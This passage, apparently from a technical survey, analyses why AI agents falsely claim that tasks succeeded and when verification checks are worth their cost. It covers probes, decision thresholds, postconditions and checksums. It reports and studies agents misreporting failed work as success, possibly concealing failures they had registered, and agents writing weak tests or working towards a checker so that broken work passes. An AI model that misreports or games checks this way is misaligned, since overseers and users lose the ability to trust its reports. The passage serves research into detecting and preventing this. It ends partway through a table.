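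The agents must often have had enough information to correct themselves, so missing evidence can't be the whole explanation. But they also learned from the review that something looked wrong, which could change how an agent behaved if it habitually ended with a claim of success or was hiding a failure. False reports were so common before the review that these runs must have come mostly from impossible tasks, so the result doesn't show how often a review would make an agent doubt work that had succeeded.

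A better test of belief is a probe trained to detect whether the action worked, regardless of what the agent is about to report. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues trained such probes on small models. On descriptions of phone screens, the probes scored 0.77 to 0.80, while a classifier that saw only the text scored 0.59, so evidence of failure was easier to extract from the models' internal activity than from the text. The probes scored 1.00 in two simpler environments, but the researchers warn that the probes may only have picked up obvious words in the text. A probe trained on artificial examples scored 0.63 on real phone screens.

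Failed runs may be longer or come from harder tasks, so a probe can pick up on length or difficulty instead of failure itself. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore compares its probes with a baseline that uses only run length, and compares runs of the same task. To show that the model also uses the information a probe detects, researchers would have to change the internal signal and see whether the model's report changes.

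### Observations that would separate the explanations

An experiment could keep the failure the same and change one other thing at a time. The explanations predict different results:

| Change | Honest mistake | Closing habit | Reward for looking successful | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the failure obvious to the agent | Far fewer false claims | Little change | Little change if the grader still can't see it | Little change |
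| Add an easy way to finish by reporting failure | Little change | Far fewer false claims | Little change if failure still earns nothing | Little change |
| Tell the agent that someone will inspect the result | Little change | Little change | Fewer false claims if the agent tracks what graders want | Fewer false claims, or more effort to hide the failure |

For the third change, the agent must have no chance to look at the result again, because a mistaken agent might check more carefully and correct itself. The tasks should also stay the same. *Failure-Transparent Agents* compares a neutral prompt with prompts that create urgency or ask the agent to conceal the failure, but it uses different tasks for each type of prompt, so any difference in false claims could come from the tasks.

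Concealment and reward are the hardest to separate, because an agent may have learned to hide failures by being rewarded for it. Concealment differs in that the agent has registered the failure when it writes the report. *The Agent Knew* (2026) describes a suitable design for testing this, in which each task has two versions that differ in one decisive fact, and the researchers read the model's internal state before it reports. In one version of a refund task, the agent might see a record showing that the money arrived, and in the other, a record showing that it didn't.

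Suppose the agent claims success both when the refund worked and when it failed, but a probe that reads the agent's internal state for whether the refund worked gives different results in the two cases. If changing that internal signal also changes the report, and the agent admits the failure when it expects an inspection, concealment is the most likely explanation. If the probe gives the same result in both cases, the agent may have missed the failure, or the probe may be too weak to detect what the agent knows.

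## When a check is worth its cost

An agent that checks the state of its environment before reporting success would catch many of its false claims, whatever causes them. But each check takes time and money, and it can wrongly indicate that a successful action failed. An agent that checks after every command may spend more on checking than its mistakes would have cost.

### The chance of failure after a success message

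Suppose 5% of a tool's calls fail. The tool still returns "success" after 40% of those failures, and it returns "success" after 99% of the calls that work. Out of 10,000 calls, 500 fail, and 200 of these come back as successes. Of the 9,500 that work, 9,405 come back as successes. So 200 of the 9,605 success messages are false. If p is the chance that the action failed although the tool returned "success", then

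p = (0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 2.1%

A second tool fails just as often but returns "success" after only 4% of its failures. Its p is therefore about 0.2%, so its success messages are about a tenth as likely to be false as the first tool's.

The risk can be much higher when the claim comes from an agent. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested agents on computer-aided design. The agents claimed to be done in 153 of 156 attempts, but only 64.1% of these claims were right. When they had to measure the design before claiming success, 96.0% of their claims were right, though they claimed success in only 80.8% of attempts.

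### The rule

Let L be the loss from a failure that nobody notices, and R the cost of repairing one that the agent does notice. Without a check, the expected loss is p·L. With a check, the agent always pays the cost of checking, c. If the action failed, the check catches the failure with probability s, and the loss is R instead of L. If the action worked, the check raises a false alarm with probability f, which costs F. The expected loss with a check is therefore

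c + p·[s·R + (1 − s)·L] + (1 − p)·f·F

The check is worth making if this is less than p·L, which simplifies to

p·s·(L − R) > c + (1 − p)·f·F

The left side is what the check saves on average, and the right side is what it costs. Solving for p gives a threshold:

p > (c + f·F) / (s·(L − R) + f·F)

Suppose the check catches 90% of failures (s = 0.9), noticing a failure saves 100 (L − R = 100), a check costs 0.5, and 5% of working actions set off a false alarm that costs 2. The threshold is then 0.6 / 90.1, or about 0.67%. The agent should check the first tool, where a check saves 1.87 on average and costs 0.60. It shouldn't check the second, where a check saves only 0.19.

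Doctors use the same formula to decide when to test a patient. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, trace it to Pauker and Kassirer (1980), and part of it to Peirce's 1884 calculation about tornado forecasts. In the medical version, L − R is the benefit of treating an ill patient and F is the harm of treating a healthy one.

The medical version also has an upper threshold, above which the doctor should treat without testing. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* gives the example of a child with a fever in a region where malaria is common. Without a test, the fever justifies treatment, because the disease can kill and the treatment is fairly cheap. The agent's equivalent is to repeat the action without checking. If a needless repeat has a penalty of 2, the same as a false alarm, repeating becomes the better choice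 in the example once p exceeds about 11.8%. Repeating without checking could make sense for changing a setting, where a second command does no harm, but not for a refund.

False alarms can change whether a check is worthwhile. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues warn that an overly strict check may trigger needless retries when a change takes time to appear. If a false alarm leads to a second refund and costs 50 instead of 2, the threshold rises to 3.2%, and the check is no longer worthwhile even for the first tool.

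In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) measured s and f for a program that checks shell commands before they run. The program caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones. Two of its parts, which check the syntax and whether the program exists, caught half of all errors with no false alarms. If running the checks takes almost no resources and the other numbers stay the same, those two parts are worth running no matter how rare errors are. The full set is worth running only if more than about 0.2% of commands are invalid.

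### Checks that can't change the next step

The rule assumes that the agent acts on what the check finds. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) is the classic source for the idea that information is worth getting only if it could change a decision. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents that act on stored information that may be out of date, such as a customer's address.

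A check has no value if the agent would take the same next step after either result, because checking alone doesn't lower the expected loss of that step. With the first tool, an alarm raises the chance of failure from 2.1% to about 28%, and a passed check lowers it to 0.22%. Averaged over both results, the chance is still 2.1%, because checking doesn't change whether the action succeeded.

In the rule, this happens when the agent can't do anything about a failure, so R equals L and the left side is zero. It also happens when the agent ignores the check's result. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) had a language-model judge flag suspicious counts, but the agent still reported the count in 77.4% of the flagged runs. If the agent in the example ignored alarms that often, the threshold would rise to about 2.6%,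 and checking the first tool would be a waste.

Wang and colleagues also prove that higher stakes don't always call for a check. When little depends on the stored information, the agent should go ahead without checking. As the cost of an error rises, it should check first, provided the check is reliable enough and its cost is low enough. But if the check is imperfect, the agent should decline without checking once an error is costly enough. Suppose the agent can hand the task to a person at a cost of 10. A passed check leaves a 0.22% chance of failure, so once a mistake costs more than about 4,500, handing the task over is better even after a pass. The agent would then hand the task over whatever the check showed, so it has no reason to run it.

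In one experiment, the researchers kept the action and the evidence the same and changed only the size of the possible loss. Their system checked in 0% of cases when the possible loss was low, 15.8% when it was medium and 62.8% when it was high. When the possible loss was high, the system never went ahead with a harmful action, while a version that ignored the size of the loss went ahead with one in 64.2% of cases.

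### Small risks over many steps

A 2.1% risk may seem acceptable for one step. If an agent takes 20 such steps without checking, and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one hidden failure is

1 − (1 − 0.021)²⁰ ≈ 34%

With the second tool, it is about 4%. Real failures often share a cause, such as an outage, which makes a run with no failures more likely. It also means that when one step fails, several others may have failed too.

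Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, analyse a chain in which each step builds on the result of the one before. Let mₜ be the chance that the work contains an error after step t, g the chance that a step adds a new error, and ρ the chance that a check catches an error inherited from earlier steps. Then

mₜ₊₁ = g + (1 − g)(1 − ρ)mₜ

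If each step has a chance g of introducing an error, and checks catch a fraction ρ of inherited errors, the chance of an error levels off at g / (g + ρ − gρ) as the chain gets longer. Without checks, ρ is 0 and the chance approaches 100%. If g is 2.1%, checks that catch 90% of inherited errors would hold it at about 2.3%, and checks that catch only 10% would hold it at about 18%. These predictions come from a simplified mathematical model, and Anand and Singh didn't test them on real agents.

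One check at the end costs much less than a check after every step if it can cover all 20 steps, but the agent may have to redo more work. With p at 2.1%, an average of about 3.5 of the 20 steps come after the first hidden failure, and the agent must redo them if they all depend on the failed step. The 19 extra checks cost about 11.4 in the example, including false alarms. If the checks miss nothing, checking every step is worthwhile only if redoing a step costs more than about 3.3.

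### Reasons to distrust a success message

An agent can reasonably believe by default that its action worked. Early AI researchers found that they couldn't list every condition that might stop an action from succeeding, which they called the qualification problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes this problem as the need to presume that an action can succeed once a few essential conditions hold. An agent needs to know what should make it doubt that presumption.

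*Justification and Defeat* (Pollock, 1994) distinguishes two kinds of reasons for doubt. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. If something looks red, one can normally infer that it is red. Learning that it is under a red light undercuts that inference without suggesting that it is some other colour.

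When an agent has reason to distrust a tool's report, it should usually check the result rather than repeat the command, because the action probably still worked. In the earlier folder example, the chance that the folder was missing was 5.3% after the command returned no error. Learning that this command never returns errors would undercut the agent's evidence and raise the chance to 10%, which is how often the command fails. A directory listing without the folder was rebutting evidence and raised the chance to 84.7%.

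Pollock also argues against treating a very probable conclusion as settled. Suppose a lottery ticket costs a dollar and has a one-in-a-million chance of winning a billion dollars. The ticket is clearly worth buying, but someone who simply believes it will lose has no reason to buy it, however large the prize. Likewise, an agent that records that an action succeeded, without recording its remaining doubt, has no reason to check the result, even when a great deal depends on it.

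Several recognisable conditions raise p:

- **The response would look the same either way.** An empty response is weak evidence if the command prints nothing whether it works or fails. A message that returns the new record's contents is better evidence, provided that the tool read them from the database and didn't just repeat the request.
- **The tool is known to fail silently.** Dip and colleagues found that 11 of 15 public research APIs returned an ordinary-looking response to at least one plausible mistake, such as a misspelled filter value. In one case, the count was 691 times too large. An agent that has guessed a parameter's name has particular reason to be suspicious.
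- **The action has several parts.** If each of ten database inserts has a 1% chance of failing silently, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one is missing is 9.6%.
- **Others can change the same data.** The success message may have been true when the tool sent it but false by the time the agent relies on it. A check just before the next step is then more useful than one just after the write.

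The loss also grows when later steps depend on the action, because a hidden failure can spoil them too. Irreversible effects matter most when they come next. Suppose an agent copies some files and then deletes the originals. A failed copy is easy to repair before the deletion, but afterwards the files may be gone, and a check would only reveal the loss. The agent should therefore check before the irreversible step, while R is still much smaller than L.

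### Whether an agent can know p

An agent will rarely know what share of its failures a tool reports as successes, but it only needs to know whether p is above the threshold, and a rough guess is often enough. If noticing a failure saves 10,000 instead of 100 in the example, the threshold is below 0.01%, so nearly any doubt justifies a check. If it saves only 1, the threshold is 60%.

Between these extremes, an agent can estimate p from past checks. Dip and colleagues estimate the false-alarm rate of some of their checks as 1 / (n + 2), where n is the number of clean examples on which the check has held. This is the rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that hasn't happened yet. If success messages have proved true every time they were checked, the formula puts p below 0.67% after about 150 checks, or a few more if the checks sometimes miss failures.

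An agent's own confidence can also help it decide whether to check, but only after correction. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) asked a model how confident it was in its answers to factual questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.618. Adjusting the stated confidence using past results reduced the gap to 0.029. Wang and colleagues reduced a similar error from 0.319 to 0.082 for stored information. Ding and colleagues also tested a simple game in which the model had to decide whether checking was worthwhile, and found that even a small reasoning model could follow the best strategy when they gave it the probabilities.

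A harder problem is that p can change. An update may make a reliable tool start failing silently, and an agent that has stopped checking won't notice. *ToolGate* (2026) notes that a single run shows the outcome with a tool call or without it, but not both. An agent that skips a check therefore doesn't learn what it would have found.

Factories have a similar problem with incoming parts. Papadakis describes statistician W. E. Deming's criterion that a factory should inspect either every part or none, depending on the costs and the share of defects. The criterion assumes that someone continuously monitors the production process for changes in quality. An agent could similarly check tools it normally trusts from time to time. These checks may be worthwhile even when p is below the threshold, because the threshold doesn't account for what a check reveals about later actions.

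### Whether to check everything

Checking every action would avoid the need for these estimates, and always checking is the right policy for some kinds of action. If every refund from a certain tool has the same p and similar stakes, the rule gives the same result each time. When that result is to check, "always check refunds" is a simple and correct policy. Applying the same policy to every action causes problems.

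Wang and colleagues compared three policies on AppWorld, in 200 runs where the agent's stored information was sometimes out of date.

| Policy | Tasks completed | Runs with a harmful action | Average cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 35.5% | 19.5% | 0 |
| Check selectively | 28.0% | 10.0% | 2.09 |
| Check everything | 11.0% | 8.5% | 5.60 |

Compared with never checking, selective checking reduced task success by 7.5 points and harm by 9.5 points. Checking everything reduced task success by another 17 points and harm by only another 1.5. Even ignoring the resources the checks use, checking everything is better than checking selectively only if a harmful action is more than 11 times as bad as a completed task is good. One reason for the poor result is that the agent carried out only 55% of the safe actions.

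On ToolSandbox, another simulated environment, checking everything instead raised task success from 68.2% to 74.6%, slightly above the 73.9% for selective checking. Selective checking led to far less harm (7.0% against 28.0%), but it also let the agent act in fewer cases. Checking everything cost more than selective checking in both environments.

False alarms are also a bigger problem when failures are rare. With the second tool in the example, about 96% of alarms would be false. *HALLMARK* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about checking citations with language models. The models cost about a hundred times as much as simple rule-based tools and are worth using mainly where errors are common or a person reviews the alarms.

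A check that rarely finds an error isn't necessarily wasteful. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, found that 85 to 95% of the rechecks that models made while solving mathematical problems only confirmed an earlier result. The researchers call this overuse, but if the remaining 5 to 15% caught real errors, the rechecks could still be worthwhile under the rule. When the researchers used past results to suppress the rechecks least likely to find an error, the models used up to 20.3% fewer tokens with about the same accuracy, which is better evidence of waste.

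## What makes a check independent: reading back, postconditions and checksums

Suppose the first tool from the previous section issues refunds, so 2.1% of its success messages are false. The agent checks by querying the payments database. Like the check in that section, the query catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm after 5% of successful refunds. If it passes, the chance that the refund failed is

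(0.021 × 0.10) / (0.021 × 0.10 + 0.979 × 0.95) ≈ 0.2%

Suppose instead that the agent reads a cache (a temporary copy of the data), and that the tool based its success message on the same out-of-date cache. Whatever made the tool's message false will also make the check pass. The probabilities 0.10 and 0.95 both become 1, and the chance of failure stays at 2.1% however many times the agent checks.

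The difference between the two checks comes down to one ratio:

P(check passes | action failed, tool returned "success") / P(check passes | action worked, tool returned "success")

A check is independent if this ratio is below 1. Multiplying the odds of failure by the ratio gives the odds of failure after the check passes, so a lower ratio makes a pass stronger evidence of success. The ratio is about 0.11 for the database query and 1 for the cache.

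Both probabilities assume that the tool returned "success", which is easy to forget when measuring a check. The tool in this example returns an error after 60% of its failures and "success" after the rest, which are silent failures. A check that only searched the response for errors would catch 60% of all failures but none of the silent ones. A check that caught every failure that returned an error and three quarters of the silent ones would catch 90% overall, but if the tool returned "success" and the check passed, the risk of failure would still be about 0.6%, not 0.2%.

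Real checks may be worse than the one in the example. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) tested software checks that four coding agents wrote from a written specification. The agents' checks missed a violation on 18 to 35% of the tasks and rejected a correct program on 15 to 27%. At those rates, a pass would lower the 2.1% only to between 0.45% and 1.0%.

Whether a check is independent depends on where its evidence comes from, not who gathers it. An agent can therefore run an independent check on its own work. A second tool, even one from another supplier, does not provide an independent check if it reads the same cache as the first.

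### Reading the object back

In the simplest state check, the agent writes a record, fetches it by its identifier with a separate read-only tool, and compares the result with what it meant to write. This catches a write that never arrived or went to a different record.

Reading back would also catch forged success messages like the one on the shopping site described earlier. There, the agent could have opened the order to check for the return. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* attributes that failure to the agent not checking the result. Four of the six text-based agents in the study ended 99 to 100% of their runs on altered sites by declaring the task complete, and 54 to 85% of those runs had failed.

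A read-back misses an error if the read and the write share a layer that hides the error. On Linux, a program that writes a file normally gets a success code once the data is in the operating system's memory. *Things that go wrong with disk IO* (2025) explains that the data may not have reached the disk by then, and the program must call fsync to make sure it has. An agent that reads the file back immediately will normally get the contents from that same memory, so the check passes even if a power cut a second later would destroy the file.

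Even fsync can fail. *Can Applications Recover from fsync Failures?* examined three Linux file systems and found that, after a failed fsync, all marked the data in memory as clean, which normally means it is already on disk. None of the five widely used applications in the study, including PostgreSQL and SQLite, handled such failures well enough to rule out lost or corrupted data.

The value of reading a file back from memory depends on the postcondition. It is a good test if the next step only needs to open the file, but hardly a test at all if the file must survive a crash.

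An independent check is also useless if the agent never runs it. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues state as a principle that a system should verify an action's effect without relying on the tool's response. But their procedure runs its check only when the response is ambiguous. If the response reports success, the procedure accepts it without checking, so it would miss a false success message.

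### Testing the whole postcondition

The idea of a postcondition comes from work on proving programs correct. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced the notation

P {Q} R

which means that if P is true before program Q runs, and Q finishes, then R is true afterwards. P is the precondition and R the postcondition. One of his examples is a program that divides x by y and returns a quotient q and a remainder r. Its postcondition is

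r < y and x = r + y × q

Hoare calls this formula a "necessary (but not sufficient)" condition for the program to be correct. A program could satisfy it without doing the division, by overwriting its inputs with x = 0 and y = 1 and returning 0 for both q and r. To rule this out, the postcondition must also require that x and y still have their original values.

Tests of an agent's actions can have the same gap. In the invoice example from the first section, a check that only looks for the row would pass even if the tool had entered $50 instead of $500. If four in five of the tool's silent failures leave a row with an error like this and the rest leave no row, the check catches only a fifth of them, and a pass lowers the risk of a silent failure from 2.1% to 1.7%. Repeating the check won't help because it will miss the same errors. The full postcondition catches both wrong and missing rows.

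The expected amount must not come from the tool's response. If the tool misread the request and returned "recorded $50", the response and the row would agree even though both were wrong. Comparing the row with the agent's request catches this error, but not one the agent made when it read the invoice. To catch that, the agent has to compare the row with the invoice or the user's instructions. Hoare likewise considers a program's most important property to be "whether it accomplishes the intentions of its user".

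It can also help to run the test before the action, when it should normally fail. If it already passes, a later pass is no evidence that the action did anything.

A test can also pass because a different operation produced the result it checks for. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes an example from Django, a framework for building websites. Programs often hold output in memory and send it on only when something tells them to "flush" it. A wrapper around Django's output ignored explicit requests to flush. Qwen3-Coder-30B, given the task of fixing this, made the wrapper flush after every write but left explicit requests broken. The official test still passed, because it wrote some text, requested a flush, wrote more text, and then checked only whether any flush had happened, and the writes had already caused one.

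When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes just before the explicit request, Qwen's repair failed and another model's repair passed. Qwen's repair also crashed on outputs that accept writes but can't flush, though such outputs had worked before. This is only one case with a small model, but it shows why a test should isolate the effect of the action it is meant to confirm.

### Counts and totals

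Fetching every object takes a lot of time and compute when an action affects thousands of them, so an agent may compare counts instead. If it inserts 500 rows into a table that had 12,000, the table should now have 12,500. Comparing counts catches a batch that stopped halfway. It would also have helped the agent that reported revenue of $32,000 from half of the rows, if that agent could get the total row count from somewhere other than the truncated response.

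The expected count must come from the request or the source data, not from the tool's output. If the tool inserts 250 rows and returns "250 rows inserted", the table will contain exactly 250 more rows, even if the request called for a different number.

A row count can be correct even when the contents are wrong, because one missing row and one duplicate cancel out. Comparing the sum of the amounts catches most wrong amounts, but it misses errors that cancel out and payments recorded under the wrong customer. If other people are using the table, the count may also change for reasons unrelated to the agent.

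Bank audits are checks of this broad kind. Saltzer, Reed and Clark point out in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984) that these audits find both human mistakes, such as a withdrawal from the wrong account, and faults in the database software. Because the audits will find the remaining faults, the bank may be better off with cheap software that rarely makes such errors than with costly software that never does.

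### Checksums, and where to compare them

A checksum reduces a whole file to a short value. To check a copy, a program computes the checksums of the original and the copy and compares them. The files differ if the checksums do, and are very probably identical if the checksums match. A good 32-bit checksum misses about one in 4.3 billion accidental changes. A checksum that merely adds up the bytes is less reliable, because it stays the same when two bytes swap places.

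Saltzer and colleagues use a file transfer to explain where the comparison should happen. Computer A reads a file from its disk and sends it over a network to computer B, which writes it to its own disk. Either disk can fail, either computer can make a mistake while copying data in memory, the network can lose or alter part of the file, and either computer can crash halfway. Making every step reliable would require every program involved to be correct.

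The alternative is one check at the end. Computer B reads the finished file back from its disk, computes the checksum and sends it to A. The program declares success only if this checksum matches that of the original file. This catches damage from any step in between, including damage with causes nobody thought of.

A case from MIT shows what can happen without the final check. A network there verified a checksum each time data travelled from one gateway (a computer that connects two networks) to the next. Programmers assumed this made the whole transfer reliable, but nothing protected the data while it was inside a gateway. One gateway had a fault that swapped two neighbouring bytes about once in every million, so a 100,000-byte file had nearly a 10% chance of damage each time it passed through. The fault corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare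 them by hand with old printouts.

Checks along the way can still save time. If a network loses one message in a hundred, a file of 100 messages arrives complete only 37% of the time, and a file of 500 messages less than 1% of the time. Resending each lost message is much faster than resending the whole file after every failed comparison. But intermediate checks don't replace the final one. Saltzer and colleagues present their argument as a guideline because identifying the ends takes care.

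A tool's success code may be only an intermediate check, since it can mean just that a server has accepted the agent's request. Saltzer and colleagues give a similar example from ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, which confirmed every message it delivered. Applications had little use for these confirmations because they needed to know whether the receiving computer had acted on the message.

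A matching checksum shows that two copies agree, but not that the agent copied the right file. If a user asked for this year's budget and the agent copied last year's, the checksums will still match.

The reference value can also be wrong. If A's disk returns damaged data and the program computes the reference checksum from it, the damaged copy will match. Saltzer and colleagues therefore store a checksum with each file in advance. But if an update never reaches the disk, the old contents still match the old checksum. To detect this, the agent has to compare the file with the contents it intended to write.

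An agent can also make the reference unreliable. In a case from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), an agent had to make a slow database query faster without changing its results. When the original query hadn't finished after 5 minutes and 2 seconds, the agent copied the database, added indexes to speed up the copy, ran the original query there, and used that output as the reference. Indexes can change the order of tied results, so this output might not have matched what the original query would return on the real database. In a successful run, the agent waited 5 minutes and 3 seconds for the original query to finish, then compared its output with the new query's.

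### Checks that can hardly fail

Rereading its own summary is one of the weakest checks an agent can make. If the agent wrote "refund issued" because the tool returned "success", those words will be there whether or not the money moved.

Asking the same model whether the work succeeded is only slightly better. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A fresh copy of the model that wrote each solution then reviewed it with read-only access to the code and estimated the probability that it was correct.

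| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

An AUROC close to 0.5 means that the reviewers could barely tell correct solutions from wrong ones. This is a more serious problem than their high estimates, which could be adjusted downwards, because no adjustment can fix it. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes similar overconfidence to agents tending to justify actions they have already committed to. That can't be the whole explanation here, since the reviewers were separate copies that had made no such commitment.

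Asking several models may not help either. When the three models predicted before starting whether they would succeed, they agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. All three had the same optimistic bias, so their agreement was little evidence that a prediction was correct.

If an agent misunderstands a task, its code and the tests it writes for that code may share the misunderstanding. This limits the tests' independence, even though running them produces new evidence. *TDD-Agent* (2026) has an agent write tests and code together and revise both. In most of its failures, the code passed the agent's own tests but failed the hidden ones. *FeatureArc* (2026) compared attempts at the same stage of the same programming task. Hidden tests passed in 52.9% of cases when the agent's last test run had succeeded and 47.9% when it had failed, so the agent's own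 test results were a very weak predictor of whether the code worked.

An agent's own tests can have assertions so weak that they pass even when the code is broken. In an example from *SWE Atlas* (2026), GPT-5.4 tested an email-processing function on messages that the function had already handled. The test asserted that the function would return 0 and leave the mailbox unchanged, so it would have passed even if the function's body were just "return 0". The reference tests used unread messages, where a working function has visible effects, such as reducing the mailbox from three messages to one.

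Real use is often a better test. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents wrote a version of make, a tool that assembles programs from source code. It passed all their tests but could build little more than a simple program. Trying it on real software exposed many missing features, which took about another week to fix.

Even a good test is weaker evidence of success once the agent has worked towards passing it. *Building to the Test* (2026) warns that if an agent can run the checker while it works, a passing score doesn't show that it built what the user asked for. The agent may have revised its work until it passed, without meeting requirements the checker doesn't cover.

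A check that always fails is as uninformative as one that always passes. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write programs that decide whether a solution to a task is correct. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79 to 96% of wrong solutions but accepted only 21 to 70% of correct ones. In the detailed records for nine of the models, 88 to 96% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution they received.

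The agents could have discovered many of these errors by testing their checkers properly. In one task, an agent wrote a checker for the work of a bank's customer-service agent. Its list of permitted operations left out a harmless query that the rules allowed. None of the agent's test cases used that query, and the agent never confirmed that the checker accepted any correct solution. The checker then rejected all nine correct solutions. Yin and colleagues suggest testing a checker on a correct solution and on other valid ways of doing the task, though they haven't measured how much this would help.

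Good checks are possible, however. GPT-6 Astra's programs accepted at most 5.4% of wrong solutions, though they accepted only 67.4% of correct ones. A pass at those rates is slightly more informative than a pass from the database query in the example.

### Looking for evidence against an action

A weak check often looks for signs of success that would be there even if the action had failed. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called BlackSwan that looks for signs of error instead. The name comes from the philosopher Karl Popper's example that no number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, while one black swan can disprove it.

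Suppose a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent can confirm the amount of the bill and the names on the invitation, and still charge someone who cancelled by message. BlackSwan holds back each action that would change data and takes the model through three steps:

1. **Expect.** The model states what the action should accomplish.
2. **Suspect.** It lists specific ways the action could be wrong, such as a guest who didn't come, and ties each one to a part of the command.
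3. **Test.** It looks for evidence of each suspicion, using read-only actions if necessary.

The agent must list its suspicions before it looks at the evidence, because otherwise it tends to raise only those it expects to dismiss. If the evidence confirms any suspicion, the agent drafts a new action.

On AppWorld's harder test set, an agent using Qwen3.5-27B with extended reasoning completed 84.7% of tasks with BlackSwan. The best competing result was 69.8%, from ACCORD, a method that looks for evidence supporting each action. Another experiment, without extended reasoning, separated the two main ideas:

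| | Model writes its list first | Model decides what to check as it goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks for ways the action could be wrong** | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| **Looks for support for the action** | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Telling a model to be sceptical made almost no difference unless it also had to commit to specific suspicions in advance. Kaddour and colleagues found something similar when they told their reviewer models to look for bugs. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for correct and incorrect solutions, so it became more pessimistic but no better at telling them apart. The other two models improved somewhat, but those gains could be due to chance.

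On three of the four models that Oh and colleagues tried, BlackSwan cost between 1.5 and 9.4 times as much as an agent without checks. It also rejected 54.4% of the actions it examined, compared with 8.4% for ACCORD. Many of those rejections may have been false alarms, but the agent could draft the action again, so a false alarm mostly caused delay.

BlackSwan examines proposed actions, so it has no direct way to notice an action that the agent never proposes. Omissions were its most common error, at 16.1 per 100 tasks, although ACCORD left more (24.9). BlackSwan also lets an action go ahead if only the result could confirm or rule out a suspected problem, such as a network failure during the call. An agent could use the same approach after acting, by listing what the database would contain if the refund had failed and then looking for that, though Oh and colleagues didn't test this.

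### Checking before the action

BlackSwan checks actions before they run, and Althoubi argues that more checks should happen at that point. An action can cause damage that a later test doesn't cover. For example, an agent reads a file and decides to replace lines 40 to 52. If someone adds a line near the top before the edit runs, the edit overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. A test that doesn't use the damaged part of the file will still pass.

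Althoubi tested 640 edits to Python files. When the file had shifted by one line, edits that used line numbers silently damaged it 99.1% of the time. Edits that quoted the text to be replaced never went to the wrong place, as long as the software required an exact match and rejected the edit if the text appeared more than once. When the software accepted the first match instead, about 2% went to the wrong place.

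A program that refuses uncertain edits completes fewer edits. Althoubi's stricter program made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but after files had changed, it completed only 51% of single edits, compared with 98% for a program that accepted approximate matches. Whether the stricter program is worth using depends on how easily the agent can try again after a refusal.

The argument is strongest for damage that the agent can't undo. For ordinary files, it is partly an argument against narrow tests, because comparing the whole file before and after the edit would show every changed line, including the wrong ones. Althoubi created the errors artificially and tested only nine edits from a real model, so the results don't show how often agents make this mistake.

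Checks before an action can cover more than edits. *StateMirror* (2026) lists every assumption behind a coding agent's next command, such as that a file exists or a package is available, and tests each one in the current workspace. In *ToolGate*, which attaches preconditions and postconditions to tool calls, 17.6% of all rejections came from preconditions. The most common cause was a value the model had made up, such as the identifier of a file that didn't exist.

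In Hoare's notation, these methods test the precondition P. P guarantees the postcondition R only if the program Q does what it should, so Althoubi assumes that whatever carries out the action does so faithfully. A check before a refund can confirm that the payment exists and the amount is right, but only a check afterwards can reveal that the refund tool returned "success" without refunding anything.

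One check can often test both a step's postcondition and the next step's precondition. Hoare's rule for combining two programs in sequence requires the first to establish whatever the second needs. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to agents by writing conditions for each step and testing whether earlier steps establish what later ones require. In the earlier example of an agent that copies files and then deletes the originals, comparing the checksums of the copies and the originals before the deletion would test both the copy's postcondition and the deletion's precondition.

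## What to do when a check fails or cannot decide

Suppose the refund tool from the previous two sections returns "success", but the agent's query of the payments database doesn't find the refund. The refund probably worked, because by the earlier calculation the chance of failure is about 28%. If the agent repeated the refund, it would pay the customer twice about 72% of the time.

A second query that also finds nothing raises the chance of failure to about 87%, but only if the two queries' errors are independent. If refunds take ten minutes to appear in the database, a second query five seconds after the first will miss a successful refund for the same reason, so it adds almost no evidence.

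### Why a check needs three answers

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues give their checks three possible results: the postcondition holds, it doesn't hold, or the answer is unknown. If the answer is unknown, the agent should look for more evidence or choose a step that is safe whether or not the postcondition holds.

Suppose an agent pays a supplier's $480 invoice and gets a timeout. If it then finds a payment with the right amount, recipient and invoice number, the payment exists. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence. *RetryBench* lists three situations that would all produce an empty result. The number of payments the supplier eventually receives depends on the situation and on what the agent does next:

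| Next step | Request ended without effect | Request still running | Payment made but not visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Repeat with the original idempotency key** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
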